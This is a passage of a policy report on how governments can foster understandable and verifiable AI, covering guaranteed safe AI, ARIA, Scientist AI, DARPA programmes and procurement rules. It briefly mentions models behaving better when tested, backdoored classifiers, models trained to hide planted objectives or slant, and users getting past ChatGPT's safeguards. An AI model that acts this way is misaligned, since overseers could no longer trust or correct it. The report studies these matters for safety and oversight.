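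The government's most useful incentive for written reasoning would be to reward developers that commit not to train readability away. A developer could promise to disclose any rewards or penalties it applies to the reasoning text, to test the text before and after each major stage of training, and to give notice before adopting latent reasoning. The government shouldn't pay for high readability scores, because developers would then have a reason to train models specifically to score well on the test. The best time to ask for the commitment is now, while developers would give up little by keeping it. A voluntary promise is unlikely to last if competitors gain a large advantage from latent reasoning, so the commitment would be more durable if every leading developer had to make it.

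## Systems built to a specification that can be checked

Developers of readable language models hope that following a model's computations will let people make it safer. Another approach is to prove mathematically that an AI-enabled system will stay within stated limits, even if nobody understands how the AI makes its choices. The British government has committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea.

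### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

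Supporters of this design argue mainly that tests can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, as Anthropic's results suggest. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, including those no tester tried.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weak or strong. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can read, or a set of equations that experts have audited. A specification might be a plain-English instruction that another black box interprets, or a precise formula. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

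### A proof for a water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the water level must stay between 2 and 8 metres. The three parts could be as follows:

1. **World model:** each hour, the pump raises the level by u metres, where u is between 0 and 1. The town lowers it by d metres, where d is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the level starts at h, it ends the hour at h + u − d.
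2. **Specification:** the level is between 2 and 8 metres at the end of every hour.
3. **Verifier:** the network proposes a value of u, and the verifier checks the two worst cases. If the town uses as little water as possible, h + u − 0.2 must be no more than 8. If it uses as much as possible, h + u − 0.6 must be at least 2.

The verifier therefore accepts a setting only if

**2.6 − h ≤ u ≤ 8.2 − h**

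At a level of 7.8 metres, it accepts any setting up to 0.4 and rejects 0.7. At 2.1 metres, it accepts only settings of 0.5 or more. Whenever it rejects a setting, a simple backup controller supplies an acceptable one.

An acceptable setting exists at every level from 2 to 8 metres. Every accepted setting leaves the level within that range, so there will also be an acceptable setting for the next hour. If the level starts within these limits, it will therefore stay within them indefinitely, as long as the world model is right.

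Engineers could also verify the network before installing it. They would divide the range of levels from 2 to 8 metres into thin slices and use the network's weights to calculate the highest and lowest setting it could output in each slice. If the settings for levels from 7.7 to 7.8 metres were always between 0.1 and 0.3, that slice would pass. If every slice passed, the verifier wouldn't need to check each hour's setting.

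The proof assumes that demand never exceeds 0.6 metres an hour. If a burst water main raises demand to 0.9 when the level is 2.1 and the pump is set to 0.5, the level falls to 1.7. The proof also assumes an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 7.5 when the true level is 7.8, the verifier will accept a setting of 0.7, and the level could reach 8.3. The specification also doesn't cover whether the water is clean or whether constant changes of setting wear out the pump.

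Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong in any hour is at most ε, the system will meet its specification for n hours with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require a world model that fails no more than about once a century. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

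### Checking without understanding

When the verifier checks each pump setting, nobody has to look inside the network. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if the AI "remains uninterpretable". People don't need to follow the proof either. They only have to understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

They do need to understand the world model and the specification, but these can be much simpler than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

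Guaranteed safe AI also avoids the conflict Rao identified, in which an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The proof for the water tank can be much simpler than the network and still be exact, because it only rules out certain results and doesn't describe what the network does at each water level.

Lenders already use a modest version of this idea, called monotonic constraints. These guarantee that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk, however complicated the rest of the model is. But they don't explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. A proof can replace an understanding of the model when the aim is to prevent a harm defined in advance, but it can't replace reasons that the law entitles a person to receive, and it won't reveal a fault that nobody thought to specify.

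### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme originally had three strands: mathematical tools, an AI "gatekeeper" that would use them, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give one nonprofit £18 million for the gatekeeper's machine learning. Nine research teams joined the applications strand in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

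In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the £18 million. ARIA moved that money to the mathematical tools.

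ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The plan says that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

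ARIA is funding eight projects, with £22 million in total, that use AI to write software with proofs of security. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call for proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

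The programme has produced few results so far. One of the teams working on physical systems interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is still working with companies to build and test tools. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't show that a guarantee can make an AI controller safe in practice. The red team's attacks should provide better evidence, because an attacker can look for the assumptions a proof relies on.

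The change of direction is reasonable because software is easier to model than a power grid or a hospital, and results come sooner. But it largely leaves out the question of whether a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI safe to use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, which could keep hackers out of a waterworks but wouldn't stop the waterworks' own AI from overfilling the tank.

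### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most uses. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, SoTA Letters, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI now does much of this work. The SoTA Letters piece cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models had to write code with a valid proof for each of more than 12,000 specifications. They succeeded 82% of the time in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression program, into the proof language Lean. The team proved that compressing and then decompressing any file returns exactly the original.

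Writing code with a proof that it meets its specification is a good use for an AI that people don't fully trust, because the checking program rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Proof checking is also harder to game than ordinary testing, because a proof has to cover every case, while an AI can write code that passes a list of tests and fails elsewhere.

For AI controllers, Ammann hopes to use "neural certificates". A certificate is a function that guarantees the system behaves as required, and it is hard to find but easy to check. In the water tank, it could be the distance between the current level and a target of 5 metres. If a verifier showed that this distance always shrinks by at least 10 centimetres an hour when the level is more than a metre from the target, the level would have to return to within a metre. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a large power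 grid, but researchers could train a neural network to find one and then check it separately.

Deciding what to prove remains just as hard when proofs become easier to produce. A compression program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the zlib theorem, because decompression would return the original. The specification needs a separate requirement that files get smaller, and another for speed if speed matters. Someone has to notice when such requirements are missing, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on people's ability to audit specifications and assumptions.

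AI that finds proofs can remove only part of the work of building a verified system. If finding the proof takes 90% of the work on a project and AI does all of it, the total work falls by a factor of ten. Any further savings require AI that also helps people write and check specifications. A buyer or regulator also needs evidence that the proof applies to the software actually running and that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

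### Scientist AI

Harms such as dangerous medical advice are very hard to specify precisely. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes using an AI with no goals of its own to estimate the probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Scientists could use it for research, and companies to check the actions that AI agents propose.

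Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed version:

1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. If a blogger writes "this drug is safe", the record becomes "this blogger wrote that the drug is safe". Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as facts.
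2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Whether the drug is safe becomes an unknown that helps explain what people wrote, so the predictor has less reason to imitate them.
3. For harder questions, an "explainer" suggests intermediate statements, such as "the trial was too short to reveal liver damage". The predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them in its answer, and people can read them.
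4. A guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm from an action with the chance if the system does nothing. It blocks the action if the difference is too large.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and the predictor estimates a 1% chance of serious harm if the agent deletes them and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. Deleting the files would make the odds of harm about ten times as high, so a guardrail that blocks any action that more than doubles those odds would block the deletion.

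Developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A system rewarded for correctly predicting bank runs could learn to announce them, because the announcement might cause a run. Scientist AI avoids this incentive by training on a fixed set of data. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, but its training doesn't favour answers that cause particular effects.

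Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

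The researchers argue that R should be tiny because causing a major disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct reward for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the numbers in the example are invented, and the theorem offers little reassurance until someone can estimate the real ones. The researchers also specify what the labelling software must do, but they don't supply a finished method.

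The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents that other people build around the predictor. The readable statements should expose some hidden reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might encode beliefs it can't express in words.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

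The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. In LawZero's announcement (2026), ministers from both countries cited national control over AI as well as safety. The interest in national control probably helped LawZero win far more public money than a safety argument alone would have.

### Learned perception with written rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to combine neural networks with written rules in a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) wrote that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, whereas rule-based systems can come with assurances but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reports that the agency chose four teams for the three-phase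 programme.

In its description of the ANSR programme, DARPA points out that if a drone's learned software is unreliable in new conditions, the drone will keep switching to its backup controller and may never complete its mission. DARPA hypothesises that background knowledge and explicit reasoning will help the learned software handle new situations and provide evidence that the system is safe.

DARPA's description gives no test results. One of the funded groups, at Vanderbilt University, says on its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that it expects shorter training and greater robustness to noise and attacks. But the group also acknowledged that claims for this kind of AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

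*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a similar system for choosing where a drone should land, though it doesn't appear to be part of ANSR. A neural network labels the parts of a camera image and builds a map of the scene. A separate program applies safety rules to the map and records which facts led to its conclusion. People can change the rules without retraining the network. The system assessed landing sites more robustly than small, purely learned systems in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials that included real hardware.

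Its main weakness was perception. If the network labels a pond as grass, the program will correctly apply its rules to a false description and may approve the pond as a landing site. An investigator could later see from the record that the program relied on "grass", but not why the network made the mistake.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody knows how to model people, economies or living cells well enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. For example, it could allow for every action a person might plausibly take instead of predicting one. This can make a model more trustworthy, but also useless. If the water tank's model allowed demand of up to 2 metres an hour, no controller could pass, because the pump adds at most 1 metre an hour and the tank could run dry whatever the controller did.

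They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need a good understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker could succeed with one plan, without the model covering every plan that a verifier needs. In their proposal for machines that make DNA, for example, engineers could plausibly prove that a machine will refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require a model of biology that doesn't exist.

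The list of pathogens is also an incomplete specification, since it leaves out any that nobody has discovered or designed yet. Incomplete specifications are particularly dangerous with a capable AI, because it may find a harmful way to satisfy the exact wording. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need someone to define what the AI should do. They add that outsiders can read and challenge a written specification, which they can't do with preferences stored in a network's weights. This helps a regulator, but only if the outsiders notice what is missing.

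The commercial objection is that companies want agents that act, and a system that only answers questions or keeps stopping to check may lose to one that doesn't. Bengio answers that companies could keep their agents and use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of their approach to fall over time, because developers can reuse specifications and proof tools for each new system. AI-written proofs make this more likely. But ARIA's experience supports the objection, since developers released powerful models before anyone had built a gatekeeper for them.

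Governments could remove some of this disadvantage by requiring every seller of a particular product to provide a guarantee. DNA synthesisers and pump controllers are good candidates, because a regulator can state the limits precisely and test many of the assumptions. A similar rule for general-purpose chatbots would be premature, since nobody can yet write a specification that covers all the harm a conversation might cause.

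## Federal research money for interpretability

A government can't require guarantees or explanations until someone has invented reliable ways to produce them. DARPA has paid for research on such methods since 2017, first through a four-year programme called Explainable AI (XAI) and now through AI Forge, which it announced in June 2026.

### What Explainable AI paid for

DARPA intended XAI to help intelligence analysts decide which of a system's many alerts are worth reporting, and to help operators decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. The agency chose 11 teams to build systems that gave these people useful explanations, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019).

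Some teams altered neural networks so that they learned more recognisable features or produced an explanation with each answer. Some built inherently interpretable models, and others fitted a simple model to a black box's outputs, as LIME does. A team led by Charles River Analytics used a method closer to today's mechanistic work. It looked inside a network for signs of human-named concepts, removed and restored each concept to measure its effect, and turned the results into a written account for the user.

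DARPA initially assumed that the most accurate methods are usually the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a chart they call notional. Rudin, who disputes the trade-off, criticised DARPA's original version of the chart for having no data behind it. By 2021 the programme's managers had partly changed their minds, because they had seen explainability improve performance.

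In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek (2021), the programme's manager, gave the example of a technique called Guided Zoom. It checks whether the part of an image that led to the network's first guess resembles the evidence for that answer in the training data, and can correct the guess if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft. These gains are small, and they don't show that people understood the network any better, because it was software that used the explanation.

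### Testing explanations on people

About 12,700 people took part in XAI's experiments, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Gunning and Aha describe a plan to compare four conditions:

1. Users work with a good conventional system that can't explain its outputs.
2. Users work with the new system, but see no explanations.
3. They see partial explanations.
4. They see full explanations.

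The first two conditions separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of changing the system. Suppose users make the right decision 70% of the time with the conventional system, 66% with the new one when it gives no explanations, and 72% when it gives full explanations. The explanations improve users' accuracy by six percentage points, but switching from the conventional system to the new one with full explanations improves it by only two.

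The researchers also measured whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, and whether they trusted it when they should. Results on these measures can differ. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them why an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm than at identifying the condition. Being able to predict the algorithm helps someone supervise it, but doesn't make them better at diagnosis.

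Turek reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a later review, found similarly mixed results in 20 papers on explainability. Explanations increased trust in some studies, but in others they slowed people down or made no difference to trust.

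Turek also reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. However, people in the apartment-pricing experiments corrected the model's worst mistakes less when they could see its formula, and heat maps did little to protect hospital clinicians from biased predictions. Turek's presentation gives no effect sizes for his finding, so it is hard to know how general it was. The type of explanation may matter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave people a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make a mistake whenever a hidden trigger appears. The tool generated altered images that hinted at the trigger, and users could test their guesses. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the available automated detectors. These users were actively investigating a model rather than glancing at a heat map before making a decision.

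In their 2021 retrospective, the managers found no explanation that suited everyone, since a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The psychology team had hoped to turn its theory of explanation into a working computer model, but this proved too ambitious. The managers still wanted measures of how good an explanation is that developers could easily apply.

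DARPA originally planned to test the teams on common problems, but dropped the plan so that the teams could explore a wider range of uses. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, instead developed a way to score the design of each team's user studies. This probably improved the studies, but it left no way to rank the methods against one another, and after four years regulators still had no standard test to adopt.

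### The Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House addressed interpretability again in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which covers deregulation, worker training and semiconductors, among other topics. The plan, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. It treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme led by DARPA, priority for interpretability in the next national plan for AI research, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, but it places no requirements on companies.

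AI Forge is the research programme. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and works closely on it with CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST. In January 2026 eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on what to study. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting research agenda, sets five challenges for interpretability:

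1. Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour, and use them to predict what it will do.
2. Trace a failure that emerges after many steps, without access to the model's internals.
3. Produce explanations automatically and keep verifying them.
4. Make an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory traceable.
5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they know more than the human experts.

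The last of these is mostly about checking whether results are correct, which someone could do without understanding the model. AI Forge also covers AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (making them withstand deliberate attacks).

### Using causes to predict behaviour

DARPA criticizes many current methods for showing only that a feature "mattered". For example, researchers might find a component that is active whenever a model flags a possible military convoy in satellite images. The component may respond to sand-coloured paint, but the paint might not affect the decision if the model relies on the spacing between vehicles.

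The researchers can test this by holding the component at its average value. If the share of convoys the model flags falls from 80% to 30%, the component is a cause. If it stays at 80%, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be compensating for its loss.

DARPA also wants to predict the model's behaviour in new conditions. The researchers might predict that the model will flag only about 30% of white-painted convoys in snow, because the component will be inactive. If it flags 75% in a test, their explanation has missed something important, which an operator would much rather learn before a mission.

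OpenAI's researchers did this on a small scale when they used a circuit to predict that their sparse model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. But they worked by hand, on models far smaller than those DARPA has in mind. The agenda also covers how a model's internal logic changes while it is in operation, since an update may make a correct explanation wrong.

### Verifying explanations that software writes

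DARPA also wants software that turns a model's raw behaviour into explanations for different users, since experts can't explain every output by hand. The software would cover images, sound and other sensor data as well as text. The agenda warns that it could produce fluent but false explanations that people trust too much, so it calls for continuous verification.

A system could do this by having one model write an explanation, such as "the alert came from the vehicle's speed". Separate software would then change only the speed and check whether the alert disappeared. The user would see only explanations that passed this test.

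Suppose the first model writes 1,000 explanations a day, of which 100 are false. If the check catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, users see 855 true explanations and 20 false ones, so about 2% are false, compared with 10% without the check.

The improvement depends on the check making different mistakes from the writer. If both are language models with similar training, the check may accept the same false explanations the writer produces. At a detection rate of 30%, users would see 70 false explanations, or nearly 8% of the total. The rate also depends on which cases people look at, and operators mostly want explanations for strange events, where the writer is more likely to be wrong. If half the explanations of strange events are false, about 17% of those that pass even the better check will be false.

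These rates are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by planting causes they control, as in the test with the professor's note. They would need to plant these causes in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.

### What universities receive

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a call for universities to describe their abilities, outlines several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The call drew nearly 130 responses. The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. Universities send in short proposals, the best teams present theirs at a "Pitch Day", and a council chooses the winners.

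The first round capped each project at $1.5 million for salaries, travel and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Projects also receive cloud computing and credits for frontier models, with no fixed limit. Each university may submit one proposal per round, so a university with several strong interpretability groups must choose between them. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

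The first round had closed by late August 2026, when GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, listed 129 institutions and no active projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page listed no winners in late October either. That month, the Department of War gave a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in a press release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*), but didn't specify the period or who would pay. If each project received the first round's maximum, $40 million would cover at most 26 projects across all three research areas.

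The offer of models may be of limited use for interpretability. Credits normally let researchers send prompts to a model and read its replies, which is enough to study long failures from the outside. Finding the internal causes requires access to the model's activations, which the published terms don't guarantee. Teams could instead work on models with downloadable weights, but would then have to show that their methods also work on the closed models the government buys.

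AI Forge projects are also short, at one year. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, which makes sense in a field where views about neurons can change within a few months. But XAI gave its teams 18 months to demonstrate their first systems, and careful experiments with soldiers or analysts could take most of an AI Forge project.

### Whether companies underinvest

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that private industry underfunds the programme's challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge adds that companies have the models and computing power while universities do deep basic research, and that some work needs both.

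The agency gives no spending figures to support this, and AI companies generally don't disclose how much they spend on interpretability. Their publications suggest that the claim is too broad. Anthropic developed circuit tracing and reports internal analyses of its new models. OpenAI trained sparse models at its own expense and released them. Google DeepMind invested in research on sparse autoencoders and found that simpler tools worked better. Goodfire's high valuation reflects investors' expectations of future sales, not its research budget, but it shows that private money is available.

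A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Companies have good reasons to study their own language models, but much weaker reasons to study a drone's sensors or trace a failure in a military system six months after it was installed. They also have little reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them. Outside researchers, not Guide Labs, reported that changing Steerling's concepts caused more medical errors than it corrected. Public money would probably add most by paying for independent tests like this, which are not the main aim of any of the five challenges.

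The companies helped set the agenda, but they can use the results for free, so their agreement that a problem matters isn't evidence that they wouldn't have paid to solve it themselves.

### A bill to offer prizes

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would pay for results by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to run prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness. U.S. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 3 December 2025.

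According to a summary on congress.wiki, the bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The first competitions would have to begin within 270 days of the bill becoming law, and the department would have to report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first one. The competitions would concern AI systems in commercial or wide use.

None of these deadlines has started to run. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on the day the senators introduced it, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, still showed it there in September 2026 with no further activity. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

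### Paying for effort or for results

Prizes, unlike grants, put the risk of failed research on the contestants rather than on taxpayers. The government also doesn't need to guess in advance which team is best, so an unknown researcher with a good idea can win.

Contestants have to fund their work before they can win a prize. If five equally good teams compete for $1 million, each can expect $200,000 on average. A university group that needs $500,000 for staff and computing would have little reason to enter without other funding, while a large AI company could enter easily. The bill would let Homeland Security run competitions in several phases and pay promising teams before the end, although those payments would work much like grants. The full $10 million would also not cover seven AI Forge projects at the first round's limit.

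A larger difficulty is setting a prize target that contestants can't hit in some useless way. DARPA had such a target in 2005, when it gave $2 million to the Stanford team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest. S. 3336 has no comparable target. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defines interpretability as how well people can understand AI decision-making, which leaves the department to work out what to measure.

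Researchers don't agree on this either. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 77 user studies, identified 30 different qualities that researchers had measured or could measure in an explanation, including whether it was satisfying, compact, correct or actionable. It found no consensus on which ones to test or how. The obvious targets all have loopholes:

| The prize rewards | How someone could win without making a model more understandable |
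|---|---|
| Changing a model's behaviour as requested | Ask for the change in a prompt, which beat interpretability methods on AxBench |
| Predicting a model's outputs | Train a second black box to copy the first |
| Helping users make better decisions | Signal when the model is likely to be wrong, without showing why |
| Scoring well on one test of faithfulness | Choose explanations that pass this test and fail others |
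| Recovering known features from artificial data | Tune the method to the way the organisers made the data |

Results on the last target can at least be checked against a right answer. Methods have plenty of room to improve, since sparse autoencoders missed most of the features in one such test. However, a method could do well on artificial data and still fail on a real language model.

Finding hidden objectives deliberately planted in a real model seems to me the best target available, because the organisers know the answer and success would be useful for safety. But in Anthropic's auditing game, teams could find the objective by searching the training data or provoking odd behaviour. Homeland Security would have to decide whether to reward the best way of finding hidden objectives or the best use of interpretability. To reward interpretability, it could give contestants the model's weights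 but not its training data, and pay them only if they clearly beat a team that can only send prompts.

The contest would also need many models. If one team's method finds 80% of planted objectives and another's finds 60%, the weaker team would still win or tie about one time in ten in a contest with 20 models that have planted objectives. The organisers would also have to include models without planted objectives and subtract points for false alarms, or a team could win by reporting a hidden objective every time. Planting objectives that don't resemble one another takes skill and computing power, and the organisers would need a new set for each contest because contestants would study the old one.

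Building such a set is a good use for a grant. AI Forge could pay a university to do it within a year, and its open-source rule would make the finished models public, though the team would need to keep some back for the contest.

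## Federal purchasing as an incentive

When an agency buys a finished AI system, it can reward interpretability by paying more for a system that people can understand. Federal agencies have no general policy of doing this. Under rules in place since April 2025, they ask vendors for documents, test results and records, but no rule requires a vendor to show how a model works inside.

### The budget office's rules for using and buying AI

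The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memos on AI on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that medical diagnosis, decisions about public benefits and risk scores for bail are high-impact.

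Before starting a high-impact use, an agency must test the system and assess its likely effects, and someone who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The agency must stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

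Agencies don't have to examine a model's internals when they test it. An agency without access to the model or its code can send it queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game had much the same access. Only one sentence in M-25-21 favours understandable designs. Under it, agencies' policies should aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but agencies don't have to look for such a model or justify choosing an opaque one.

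Agencies also decide which of their own uses are high-impact. According to Washington Technology's opinion article *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), civilian agencies listed more than 50 uses of language-based AI in procurement or administration in 2026 and labelled only one high-impact. Many of the others may be minor, but the lower label also saves an agency a lot of work.

The second memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, covers purchases. Agencies must test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable. When they run their own evaluations under a contract, they should use data that the vendor can't see, which makes it harder for vendors to train a system to pass.

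M-25-22 also encourages agencies to obtain documentation that supports "explainability", which it defines as the ability to give "evidence or reasons for system output". This definition is almost the same as the first of NIST's four principles, but it omits NIST's requirement that the explanation be correct. An agency could therefore satisfy the definition with a persuasive explanation that doesn't match what the model did.

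A footnote to the OMB memo may be more useful. It lists factors that agencies can count in a bid's favour, including open-source licences for AI models and thorough documentation of how the vendor developed them. OMB wanted agencies to avoid depending on one vendor. But an agency that received a model's weights under an open licence could also let researchers inspect them, so the rules already allow a limited preference for systems that outsiders can examine.

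### What language model vendors must disclose

OMB added rules for large language models in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04. The memo carries out an executive order that requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
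- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency that needs more information can request the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. System prompts are especially informative because they directly influence the model's answers and anyone can read them. But these disclosures only describe what the developer did to the model and how the model performed in tests, not how it computes an answer.

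M-26-04 also tells agencies to avoid making vendors disclose model weights, where practicable. This protects trade secrets but makes the neutrality principle hard to enforce. Under that principle, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Testers can find a political slant by questioning a model, but they can't tell from its answers whether the developer intended the slant. A developer could also train the model to conceal it, as Anthropic's researchers did with their model's objective. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

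Agencies may use the disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in the solicitation. They could therefore give credit for good evidence about a model's internals without a new law. However, the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and that is soon for a company deciding whether to redesign a model.

### Recorded steps in the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, issued contract clause 552.239-7001 on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and will receive or produce government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

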